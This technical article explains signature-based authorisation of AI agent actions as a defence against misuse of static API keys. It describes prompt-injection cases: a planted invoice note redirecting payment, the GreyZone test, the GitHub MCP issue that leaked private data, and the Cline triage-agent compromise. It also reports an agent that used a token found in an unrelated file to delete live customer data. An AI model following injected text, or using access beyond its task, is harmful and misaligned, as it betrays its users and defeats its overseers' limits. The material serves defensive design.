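# Replacing static API keys with signature-based authorisation for AI agent actions

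## What does a service learn from an API key?

An API key is a string of characters that an online service issues to a customer, whose software sends it with every request. The service treats the key as permission to carry out the request. (API stands for application programming interface, the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Software has used API keys for years, and many AI agents now use them too. Under signature-based authorisation, a proposed replacement, someone with the right to approve an action signs a statement of that one action, and the service checks the signature before it acts. The argument for the change is that a service can conclude little from an API key about the request that came with it.

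### Agents and their tools

An AI agent is a program that carries out actions chosen by a language model, which by itself only produces text. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision".

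An AI agent acts through tools. A developer gives the model a list of them, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and fills in the values. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". The runtime, which is the program around the model, turns the message into a request to an outside service and passes the answer back to the model, which then picks its next step.

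Many agents share one format for this, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. In an example from MCP's *Tools* (2026), a model that needs a weather report names the tool `get_weather` and supplies the location "New York". The document describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may find and call them based on its own reading of the situation. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The MCP blog (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits.

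The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional (*Authorization*, 2026). It directs tool servers that communicate with an agent on the same machine to take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. In practice, these credentials are often API keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which work in much the same way. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegating limited access.

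Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may make it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. An API key does not separate the two, because the service treats possession of the string as proof of both identity and permission.

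### Paying invoice 1187

Suppose that the office manager of a small firm tells an agent to pay invoice 1187, which is for 480 euros, to a supplier called Lindqvist Paper. The supplier's bank account is account A. The firm uses an online payments service, which has issued it an API key, and the agent has a tool for making payments. The agent opens the invoice, reads the details and writes a tool call. The runtime attaches the key and sends something like this:

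```
POST /payments
Authorization: Bearer k7Qm2xVd...

{ "invoice": "1187", "amount": 480.00, "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "Lindqvist Paper", "account": "A" }
```

The word "Bearer" in the second line marks the API key as a bearer credential, which works for anyone who presents it, with no further proof. The key is also a static secret, which keeps working until someone changes or revokes it, so the same key used to pay invoice 1187 today can be used to make a different payment tomorrow.

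On receiving the request, the service looks up the key and applies a rule with two conditions:

> Accept if the key is valid **and** the key's permissions include the action.

"Valid" means that the service issued the key and nobody has revoked it. "The action" means a type of action, here creating a payment. Both conditions hold, so the service processes the payment.

The service does not check who currently holds the key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, notes that any person or service with access to an API key can call the API, so a copy found in a log file works as well as the original. The service also does not check who asked for the payment. The request would look the same whether it started with the office manager, a colleague who is not authorised to pay invoices, or a sentence in an email.

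This rule also doesn't check the target or the amount. Permission to create payments covers 480 euros to Lindqvist Paper and 4,800 euros to anybody else. The service can't detect whether something altered the request before it left the firm. Encryption protects the request between the runtime and the service, but a faulty plug-in or a malicious program on the firm's machine could change the account number before then, and the runtime would still attach the key.

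Some providers let a customer restrict an API key to certain operations or network addresses, so NIST's post is too sweeping when it describes API keys as giving broad access with no finer limits. A payments company may well also screen for fraud or compare the payee's name with the account. These measures are useful, but a key that can only create payments can still create this payment to the wrong account, and a fraud check relies on other evidence, to which the key adds very little.

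### The planted note

Now suppose someone has slipped a note into the invoice file saying that Lindqvist Paper has changed banks and that payments should go to account B, which belongs to a thief. The agent reads the note along with everything else, treats it as true, and writes "B" instead of "A" in the tool call. The key, the invoice number and the amount of 480 euros are unchanged. The service accepts the request because the key is valid and its permissions include creating payments.

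This is prompt injection, in which text in the material an agent reads changes what the agent does. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this variety "parameter manipulation": the agent picks the right tool but fills in a false value. In the survey's example, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A fake "correction" in the transaction record inflates the total, so the agent sends too much. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to language models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It says it is more useful to think of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that the model has real authority and an outsider can talk it into misusing that authority.

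Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, tried almost exactly this attack on Banking Assistant, an open-source application whose agents look up accounts and pay bills. An automated attack tool wrote a note for an invoice. A script acting as the user then asked the assistant to find the invoice and help pay it. In one run, the assistant chose the attacker as payee instead of the real supplier and filled in a payment method. It then asked for confirmation, as its standing instructions required, and the script did not reply. None of the twelve runs in the main evaluation ended in a payment.

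That result is only partly reassuring. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025, so the runs are a poor guide to whether current models fall for such notes more or less often. More importantly, the attack did influence the agent's choice of payee, and the safeguard that stopped the payment was a line in the agent's own instructions requiring it to ask the user first. A firm that lets its agent settle small bills without asking would have no such line. Even if the agent did ask, the office manager paying invoice 1187 would see the right supplier, the right sum and an unfamiliar account number, and would be much more likely to approve the payment than the user in the experiment, who would have seen a stranger's name.

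### Why this used to be good enough

A service relies on implicit trust when it accepts an action because a valid credential came with it, without evidence about that particular action. The matching idea on the customer's side is ambient authority, which is permission that applies to everything a program does, without anyone naming it for the action at hand. On an ordinary computer, for example, a word processor can open any file that its user can open by giving the file's name, and the operating system doesn't check what the file is for. The agent's payment key likewise works for both the office manager's errand and the thief's.

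People have long accepted that a valid key doesn't show whether a request was intended, because for a conventional program the code provides that evidence. Consider a payroll script that runs on the 25th of each month, reads a table of staff and pays each of them. Somebody wrote it and, ideally, somebody else reviewed it. A valid key is decent evidence that this script sent the request, and the script can send only a narrow range of requests. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a draft internet standard for agents, describes how developers of conventional programs settle which services a program will call, and with what permissions, before its first request. Keys leaked and scripts had bugs, but it was usually safe to infer from a valid key that the action was intended.

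An agent chooses its tools while it runs and fills in the values partly from text that strangers wrote, so nobody can read its code beforehand and list the payments it might make. Ganesan adds that, unlike a human developer using the same keys, agents start other programs that the agent's safeguards do not monitor, and they work at machine speed with no person checking each step. As a result, according to Surapani and colleagues, a service that receives an API key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised runtime or an injected call.

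This is arguably partly the customer's problem, since the service did what the key permitted and no payments company can know what the office manager intended. The customer could use a better agent, as some models resist these attacks well, but a service that receives an API key cannot tell which model is using it. Kodathala ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios based on incidents with real agents. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused half the attacks.

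### Hashes, codes and signatures

To check an action as well as a credential, a service needs evidence that depends on the request's content. Cryptography offers three tools for this, which people often confuse.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a message. The function SHA-256 turns a message *m* of any length into a string of 256 bits, written *H*(*m*). The same message always gives the same hash, but changing the account in a payment from A to B gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, there is no practical way to find two messages with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who alters the payment can attach a new hash of the altered version. A hash alone is therefore no evidence of who approved the payment.

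A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key *k*, which the sender and the service share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and sends it with the message *m*. The service runs the same calculation on the message it received and compares the results. If they match, someone who holds *k* made the tag for exactly this message. This improves on an API key because the sender never transmits the secret, and a tag for account A fails for account B. Kodathala's aiAuthZ, a checkpoint between users and their agents, works this way. Each user's message carries a tag computed over the user's identifier, the session, a hash of the text, a single-use random number and the time.

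The weakness of MACs is that the checkpoint needs a copy of the user's key to check a tag, and anyone with that key can also create tags. A service that verifies MACs could therefore forge its customers' approvals, as could anyone who broke into it.

A digital signature splits the secret in two. The signer generates a private key *sk*, which it keeps, and a matching public key *pk*, which it can give to anyone. Signing uses the private key, and checking uses only the public one:

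> *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)
>
> Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = true or false

If the signature algorithm is sound, nobody can derive *sk* from *pk* or produce a valid signature on a new message without *sk*. The service stores *pk*, the public key, so it can check its customer's signatures but cannot forge them.

| Evidence sent with the request | What the service needs to check it | Tied to this payment? | Could the service produce it alone? |
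|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The key, which arrives with each request | No | Yes |
| Hash | Nothing secret | Yes | Yes, as could anyone |
| MAC | The shared secret key | Yes | Yes |
| Digital signature | The public key | Yes | No |

The last column matters most when something goes wrong. If the firm denies ordering a payment of 4,800 euros and the service produces a log entry with a valid API key or MAC, an outsider cannot tell whether the firm made the request or the service invented it. A signature points to the holder of the private key, a property that cryptographers call non-repudiation. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of a wire transfer whose authorisation outside observers can verify by checking the signature, without determining which AI system was running at the time. A break-in at the service also does less damage, because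 the thieves get public keys, which cannot be used to sign requests.

For invoice 1187, the outcome depends on who signs and when. If the office manager's own device signs "480 euros, Lindqvist Paper, account A", taking the account from the firm's records before the agent opens the invoice, the planted note can't redirect the payment. The agent may still write "B" in its request, but the check fails because the signature was made for "A". If the runtime holds the private key and signs whatever the model writes, and the note gets the model to write "B", the service receives a valid signature on a payment to the thief. The signature proves that the key holder authorised account B, even though the office manager wanted account A.

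## How have static keys failed in the hands of AI agents?

The thief who planted the note about Lindqvist Paper didn't need a copy of the firm's API key, but other thieves do get copies, often because a developer has published a key by mistake. One security company counts the keys published this way, and another has surveyed which credentials agents' tools require.

### Keys in public files

Developers store code on GitHub, the world's largest site for this, and save their changes in batches called commits. Anyone can read the commits in a public repository (a project's store of files). The largest count of leaked secrets comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company scans public commits for strings in the formats that particular services use, and uses machine learning to find passwords and other secrets with no fixed format. It found 28.65 million new secrets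 in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of public commits grew by 43%, so developers leaked slightly fewer secrets per commit.

Most of these secrets probably have nothing to do with agents. Those most clearly related to agents are in MCP configuration files, which list the tool servers an agent can use, often with their credentials. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files, less than 0.1% of the total, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. More may work, because the company can't test every kind of credential, but the remainder probably also includes revoked keys and dummy values. GitGuardian partly blames the setup guides for popular MCP servers, which show users how to paste a key straight into the configuration file. Users then publish the file with the rest of their code.

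Coding agents also help write commits that leak secrets. Across 2025, commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the average rate. The gap closed during the autumn, and by December the rate matched that of commits written by people alone.

Leaked keys also keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Owners often don't replace a leaked key because they have copied it into so many build systems and shared files that doing so might break something.

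The figures on MCP servers that Ganesan cites come from Astrix, a company that manages credentials for software and agents. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), its researchers collected 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers. They gave each project's README file, the introduction that developers write for users, to a language model and asked it what credentials the server needed. They didn't examine the code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the actual sample was about 3,600.

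The model classified 88% of the servers as needing credentials. That 88% is made up of the 53% with API keys or personal access tokens, the 8.5% with OAuth, and another 26.4% with credentials the model could not identify. Among servers whose credentials it could identify, about 86% used static ones. Even if every unidentified server used OAuth, static credentials would still be in the majority. However, the survey is more than a year old, and a README shows what a developer recommends, which may differ from what users do.

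OAuth's share is low partly because many of the services that people want to connect to an agent don't offer it, as the security firm Trail of Bits points out in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but a tool server for a service without OAuth still needs an API key.

Both companies could gain from alarming numbers. GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing leaked secrets, and Skverer ends by promoting an Astrix product that gives agents short-lived credentials. Outsiders could repeat the Astrix survey fairly easily but would struggle to check GitGuardian's count, which depends on its own detection software. Neither company's figures show how often anyone used an exposed key to do damage, and the evidence on that comes from individual incidents.

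### Two thefts from developers' machines

Nx is a software build tool with millions of downloads a week. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. When a developer installed one, it searched the machine for credentials, including GitHub tokens, npm tokens, API keys and SSH keys (which developers use to log in to other computers). It then posted what it found in a new public GitHub repository.

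GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" Attack* (2025) reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 machines, though the number of machines is an estimate based on the number of repositories containing at least one stolen secret. Half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked. GitHub had deleted most of the repositories within a day or so, but this did not revoke the keys in them. On 28 August the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

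AI tools had a small part in this. Besides running its own search routines, the malware prompted AI coding assistants on the victims' machines to search for sensitive files. It attempted this on 366 machines, but only 95 of the assistants produced the requested list. GitGuardian concludes that many of them refused, some saying that the request looked like credential theft.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared the following month, used stolen credentials to spread. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported over 500 compromised packages. Like the Nx malware, the worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and keys to cloud services. According to *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), an alert from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, it then logged in to npm as the developer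 whose machine it had infected and added malicious code to other packages. npm accepted the changes because the developer's credentials were valid.

NCSC NZ's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) records a second wave in November 2025 that hit almost 500 packages. GitGuardian later analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines in this wave and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and tool caches, so removing a key from one file would usually have left about seven copies behind.

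Both thefts are relevant because coding agents run on these same machines and, as Ganesan notes, inherit whatever credentials they find there. Neither theft needed an AI agent, though, so neither should be counted as an agent failure.

An August 2026 variant of the worm took a different route. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) traces it to the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. The attackers took over the account and changed the source code. According to Zscaler's *Tracking Shai-Hulud* (2026), the project's own release system then built the first poisoned versions and published them to npm.

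### Agents that strangers misled

In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* showed how an outsider could get an agent to reveal private files without obtaining any credential. Two researchers at the security company tested the attack on repositories they had set up themselves. In the test, a user had connected an agent to GitHub through GitHub's official MCP server, with a token that covered a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for the agent.

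The user then asked the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. It read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and copied details from them into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could see them. The details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent's software asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but the researchers point out that many users switch this off.

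The token permitted the agent to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the harm came from doing both in the same session. GitHub's server had no bug to fix. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells software that can enforce such a rule. GitHub (2025) responded to a related danger that August by scanning for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. That would catch an agent pasting an API key into a public comment, but it would miss a salary because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

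The same weakness is more serious in build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and release software, because these jobs often hold the credentials for publishing it. Companies now run agents in these pipelines to review code and sort incoming issues. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* covers tests that the engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers disclosed in April 2026. They got agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to reveal credentials from the agents' environments by writing instructions into GitHub comments and titles.

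All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one of the commands the attack used, while Google added warnings to its agent's instructions. GitHub called the problem a known limitation of the design. Guan argued that the cause remained because the agents still read text from strangers in the same place where they hold secrets and can run commands.

A real case occurred in February 2026 at Cline, which makes a coding agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the company had set up an AI agent to sort the issues posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands. Its GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code or publish anything. However, its job shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials.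 Someone who took control of the agent could therefore tamper with files that the release job would later use.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. The npm page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked.

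Eight days later, somebody used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed another AI agent, OpenClaw. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The post states as fact that the attacker got the token by manipulating the issue-sorting agent, whereas Cline describes how an attacker could have done so, without giving evidence for each step. OpenClaw was not malicious, so the harm was slight, but somebody could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

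### A deletion with no attacker

In April 2026 an agent caused a serious loss with no outsider involved. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

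The agent needed a token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also permitted deletion of the volume, which held the live customer data. A single nine-second request deleted the data and the backups stored with it. The next morning, customers of the rental firms arrived to collect their cars, but their bookings were gone.

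The "confession" in Crane's title is text that the agent produced when he asked why it had done this. According to that text, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but a language model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The sequence of events is better established, because Railway's account agrees with most of it.

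That account comes from Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Because the token was valid, Railway's service treated the request like one from a person typing commands or an automated build job. Railway later recovered all the data and changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its website already did.

Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so every token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice clear. Both may be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens concern where a token works, while Crane wanted a limit on what it could do. A token confined to the live environment, where Crane presumably needed to manage web addresses, might still have been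 able to delete the live data.

### What proof of possession could change

In these cases, someone stole a secret, someone manipulated the agent that rightfully held it, the permission was broader than the task, or the service could not tell who was acting. Most of the cases combine several of these failures.

| Case | Secret stolen | Holder manipulated | Permission too broad | Actor unclear to the service |
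|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP test, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, it covered private repositories | Yes |
| Nx theft, 2025 | Yes | Some AI assistants | Yes, tokens could make repositories public | Yes |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes, it covered other packages | Yes |
| Build-pipeline tests, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, agents had needless tools | Not tested |
| Cline, 2026 | Yes | Probably | Yes, through shared storage | Yes |
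| PocketOS, 2026 | No, but the agent used a token meant for something else | No | Yes | Yes |

Proof of possession lets the sender of a request show that it holds a private key without revealing the key. The sender signs something new for each request, so a thief who reads one request in a log cannot use it to make another.

Signature-based authorisation helps most against theft. The day after the Nx theft, the attackers used the stolen credentials elsewhere to expose private repositories. They could not have done this with private keys that they were unable to copy off the victims' machines. Whoever published the false version of Cline would have found no reusable token to take.

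The protection depends on where the private key is kept, however, because a key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as an API key. SSH already works by proof of possession, and the Nx malware also stole SSH keys. GitGuardian and Google studied a million leaked private keys and linked 4.5% of them to certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Special hardware can store a key and sign with it without exposing it, but a worm running on a developer's machine might still use the hardware to sign a new release. Ganesan expects his design to block Shai-Hulud, but it also requires a person to approve each release.

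Proof of possession does not protect an agent from manipulation, for the same reason that a signature from the runtime would not have stopped the planted note. In the GitHub test, the agent legitimately held the credential, so its runtime would have signed both the request to read the private files and the request to publish them.

Proof of possession also doesn't narrow a key's permissions, so a key that can delete a database can still delete it. PocketOS is a less clear case, because the agent picked up a credential that Crane had made for another purpose. If only the program for managing web addresses could have used the private key, the agent would have found nothing useful in the file. But the deletion would still have gone ahead if any program on the machine could have requested a signature.

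Proof of possession helps identify who acted only if each agent has its own key. With separate keys, Railway could have seen that the request came from Crane's coding agent and not from Crane or a build job, and could have refused deletions from agents. Separate keys would still not show whether a stranger's text had prompted the request.

Cline has since stopped keeping long-lived npm tokens. Each release now carries a signed record of the source code and the automated job that produced it, so a release made with a stolen token would stand out. Such a record would have given npm no reason to reject the poisoned versions of keyv, because it would have correctly shown that they came from the project's own release system. It might still have helped investigators find the malicious change.

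## How does signing a single action work?

Proof of possession shows that the sender holds a private key. To judge a payment, a service also needs a record of exactly which payment someone approved. This record is a signed intent, a machine-readable statement of one action, its target and its limits, signed by a party entitled to authorise the action.

### Writing the intent

Suppose the office manager's own device writes an intent for invoice 1187 before the agent opens the file, taking Lindqvist Paper's account from the firm's records. In JSON, a common format for writing structured data as text, it might look like this:

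```
{
  "action": "create_payment",
  "service": "payments.example",
  "invoice": "1187",
  "payee": "Lindqvist Paper",
  "account": "A",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "nonce": "9f2c61e07ab84d3516c0e9d2785bfa43",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T15:10:00Z",
  "key_id": "office-manager-1"
}
```

The `service` field gives the address of the payments company that should act on the intent. The `nonce` is a random number that the device uses only once, and `key_id` identifies the public key that matches the device's private key. The manager approves the payment at 15:00, so the intent lasts for ten minutes.

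The device can't safely sign this text as it stands, because JSON allows many ways of writing the same data. A program that passes the intent along might remove the line breaks or reorder the fields. That would change the bytes and therefore their hash, so the service would reject the request even though the payment hadn't changed.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, solve this with rules that turn the same data into the same text every time. A program following the rules removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name, writes numbers and special characters in a fixed way and encodes the result in UTF-8. The document, also known as RFC 8785, is not an official internet standard, but other specifications rely on it. The canonical form of the intent is a single line, broken here to fit the page:

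```
{"account":"A","action":"create_payment","amount":"480.00",
"currency":"EUR","expires":"2026-12-04T15:10:00Z",
"invoice":"1187","key_id":"office-manager-1",
"nonce":"9f2c61e07ab84d3516c0e9d2785bfa43",
"payee":"Lindqvist Paper","service":"payments.example"}
```

The amount is in quotation marks because programs often round JSON numbers and the scheme would rewrite 480.00 as 480. Rundgren and colleagues tell developers to write values such as sums of money as text.

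They also forbid using the same field name twice. Otherwise an attacker could add a second `account` field, containing B, to an intent the manager had already signed. The signature would pass if the program that checks signatures kept only the field containing A, but the program that makes payments might keep the other field and pay account B.

Call the canonical text *m*. The device hashes it with SHA-256 and signs the hash with its private key:

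> *h* = *H*(*m*)
>
> *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h*)

Many signature algorithms include the hashing, in which case the device performs both steps at once. The device then gives the intent and the signature *s* to the agent, which sends both to the service. The agent never receives the private key. It can fail to deliver the intent or hold it until it expires, but if it changes any field, the signature will no longer match.

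### What the service checks

For an API key, the service checked only that the key was valid and that its permissions included the action. For a signed intent it has more to do:

1. Read the intent, and reject it if it is malformed or repeats a field name.
2. Look up `key_id`, and reject the intent if the key is unknown or revoked.
3. Rebuild the canonical text, hash it and verify the signature with the public key.
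4. Confirm that `service` contains its own address.
5. Look up the nonce. If this key has used it before, do not pay again.
6. Confirm that the expiry time has not passed.
7. Confirm that the key's owner may approve a payment of this kind and size.
8. Record the nonce and make the payment, using the values in the intent.

The service has to verify the signature before it records the nonce. If it recorded the nonce first, a stranger who had seen the nonce could send it in a fake intent, and the service would then refuse the real one. It should also record the nonce and the payment together, so that a crash can't leave an unpaid invoice marked as paid.

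The last step matters because the agent's request may also contain payment details outside the intent. Suppose the planted note has led the agent to write "B" in those details, while the intent still contains "A". A service that verifies the intent but takes the account from the rest of the request would pay the thief.

Each field in the intent prevents a particular attack. Most of these attacks require a copy of the intent. The agent has one, and another may end up in a log file.

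| Field left out | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| `action` | Present the approval as permission for something else, such as a standing order for 480 euros a month |
| `service` | Present the same intent to another payments company where the firm has registered its key, so that the firm pays twice |
| `payee` and `account` | Send the money to account B |
| `amount` and `currency` | Take 4,800 euros, or 480 units of a more valuable currency |
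| `invoice` | Use the approval to settle a different bill from the same supplier |
| `nonce` | Send the intent again and again until it expires |
| `expires` | Find an unused intent in an old log and use it months later, perhaps after the firm has cancelled the order |
| `key_id` | Sign a payment from the firm's money with the attacker's own key, if the service accepts any key it knows |

The attack in the last row works because the thief may also be a customer of the payments company, with a properly registered key. *HTTP Message Signatures*, an internet standard for signing web requests, warns that a valid signature does not prove that the right party signed. In this example, `key_id` also determines whose money the service spends, so the service must look up the public key and the paying customer in the same record.

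That record should specify the signature algorithm too. Backman and colleagues describe an attack on services that let the sender choose it. The attacker selects a message authentication code (MAC) instead of a signature, and a careless service checks the MAC using the customer's public key as the shared secret. Anyone can obtain the public key, so the attacker can compute a code that passes.

### Replays and retries

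A replay is a captured valid request that somebody sends again to repeat its effect. To prevent replays, the service keeps a list of the nonces that each key has used. It can delete a nonce once the intent expires, because the expiry check will then reject any further copy. If the service receives *r* intents a second and each lasts at most *L* seconds, the list never needs more than *r* × *L* entries. At 100 intents a second, each lasting ten minutes, that is 60,000 entries, a small amount of data. The service must refuse intents with expiry dates far in the future, or the list will grow. If the service runs on several computers, they must share the list, or a thief could send one copy to each.

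A time limit without a list of nonces only shortens the period in which a replay can succeed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, requires customers to sign their requests and rejects most requests that arrive more than five minutes after the time written in them. *Security Evaluation on Amazon Web Services*, a study from around 2020, found that replays worked within the time limit, although the researchers could not alter the signed parts of a request. A replay within five minutes does little harm for many cloud requests, such as reading a file, but a replayed payment could cost the firm another 480 euros.

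An honest agent may also need to send the same request twice because of a network failure. Suppose the service pays Lindqvist Paper but the connection drops before its answer reaches the agent. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it tries again. If the service replies only with an error about a used nonce, the agent may report that the payment failed. The office manager then approves a new intent with a new nonce, and the firm pays twice.

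To solve this, the service stores the result of each payment with its nonce. When an identical intent arrives, the service returns the stored result without paying again. It can't distinguish the agent's retry from a thief's replay, because both are exact copies, but it doesn't need to, since the agent learns that the supplier has been paid and the thief gets no second payment. The service looks up the nonce before it checks the expiry time, so that a retry at 15:12 returns the payment's result instead of a misleading error about an expired intent.

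The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a specification for purchases through AI agents, works much like this. UCP's *Message Signatures* requires every request that changes something to carry an idempotency key, a random value that the signature covers. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop stores each key for at least 24 hours and preferably 48. If the same key arrives again with the same request body, the shop returns its earlier response. If the body has changed, the shop refuses the request, so an agent changing an order must use a new key. A shop that can't store the keys must reject requests until it can.

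However, UCP's default signatures don't have to include a time, so a captured request's signature stays valid until the sender withdraws the signing key, even after the shop no longer stores the idempotency key. UCP checkouts expire after six hours by default, which should prevent most repeat purchases. A payments service without expiring checkouts would need the expiry time in the intent.

### Signing an HTTP request

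The intent travels to the service inside an HTTP request, the kind of message that browsers and apps send to websites. An HTTP request has a method such as POST, an address, header fields and a body. RFC 9421, a standard by Backman and colleagues, defines how to sign these parts. Encryption protects a request only until the next computer decrypts it, and many companies decrypt requests at a gateway before passing them on. A signature can protect the contents all the way to the program that acts on them.

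Gateways legitimately change some parts of a request on the way, for example by adding header fields, so a signature over the whole message would often fail. Instead, the sender lists the parts that the signature covers. The sender and the service each build a text from those parts, called the signature base, and the signature is valid if the two texts match. For the agent's payment request, the signature base might be:

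```
"@method": POST
"@authority": payments.example
"@path": /payments
"content-digest": sha-256=:(hash of the body):
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest");created=1796396460;expires=1796396520;
  nonce="51be07c9d2";keyid="agent-7"
```

`@authority` is the domain the request is addressed to. The final entry lists the covered parts and gives the times, nonce and key for this signature. Since this entry is part of the signed text, an attacker can't remove an item from the list without invalidating the signature. The key, `agent-7`, belongs to the agent's runtime and is separate from the office manager's.

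The account number is in the request body, which the signature base can include only as a hash. The sender puts this hash in a header field called Content-Digest. If the sender doesn't sign that field, an attacker can change the account to B and replace the hash to match. If the sender signs it but the service checks only the signature, an attacker can change the body and leave the old hash in place, and the signature will still be valid. To protect the body, the sender must sign the Content-Digest field, and the service must hash the body it receives and compare the result with the signed hash.

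The standard lets each application decide which parts of a request a signature must cover. It permits a signature that covers none, which an attacker could attach to any request. UCP requires a signature to cover at least the method, domain and path, plus the body's hash and format if there is a body. It treats a request whose signature covers less as unsigned.

For request signatures, UCP hashes the exact bytes of the body rather than canonical JSON, and it instructs gateways not to rewrite the JSON. This works because the shop checks the signature as soon as the request arrives. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, which covers signed evidence that a customer approved a purchase, requires canonical JSON (RFC 8785) because that evidence passes through the systems of several companies, any of which may rewrite the JSON, and someone may need to check it months later.

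### Identity, request or action

A company may advertise that its agents "sign their requests" even when the signatures cover very little. Web Bot Auth, which the internet company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, is mainly a way for websites to learn whose bot is visiting. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the standard, gives the goal as letting servers verify the identity of automated clients. A bot's operator publishes a public key on its own website and signs the bot's requests with the matching private key.

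Web Bot Auth uses RFC 9421, but *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the signature has to cover only the domain the bot is visiting. The method, path and body are optional. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Google signs some of its agent's requests as an experiment. Covering only the domain may be enough for a website deciding whether to let a bot read its pages, but it is far too little for a payments service, because someone who captured the signature could attach it to a different request to the same domain until it expired. The Web Bot Auth draft recommends an expiry time of at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether a nonce has been used before.

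UCP lets an agent use one signature for both purposes, but only if the signature covers everything UCP requires. UCP rejects a minimal Web Bot Auth signature. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that knowing who an agent is doesn't establish whether to grant its request.

A signature over the full HTTP request, including the body's hash, shows that the runtime holding the key sent this particular payment. It would stop a gateway or a thief on the network from changing account A to account B, but not the planted note, which misleads the agent before the runtime signs. DPoP (an extension to OAuth) and Hardt's AAuth also work on individual requests.

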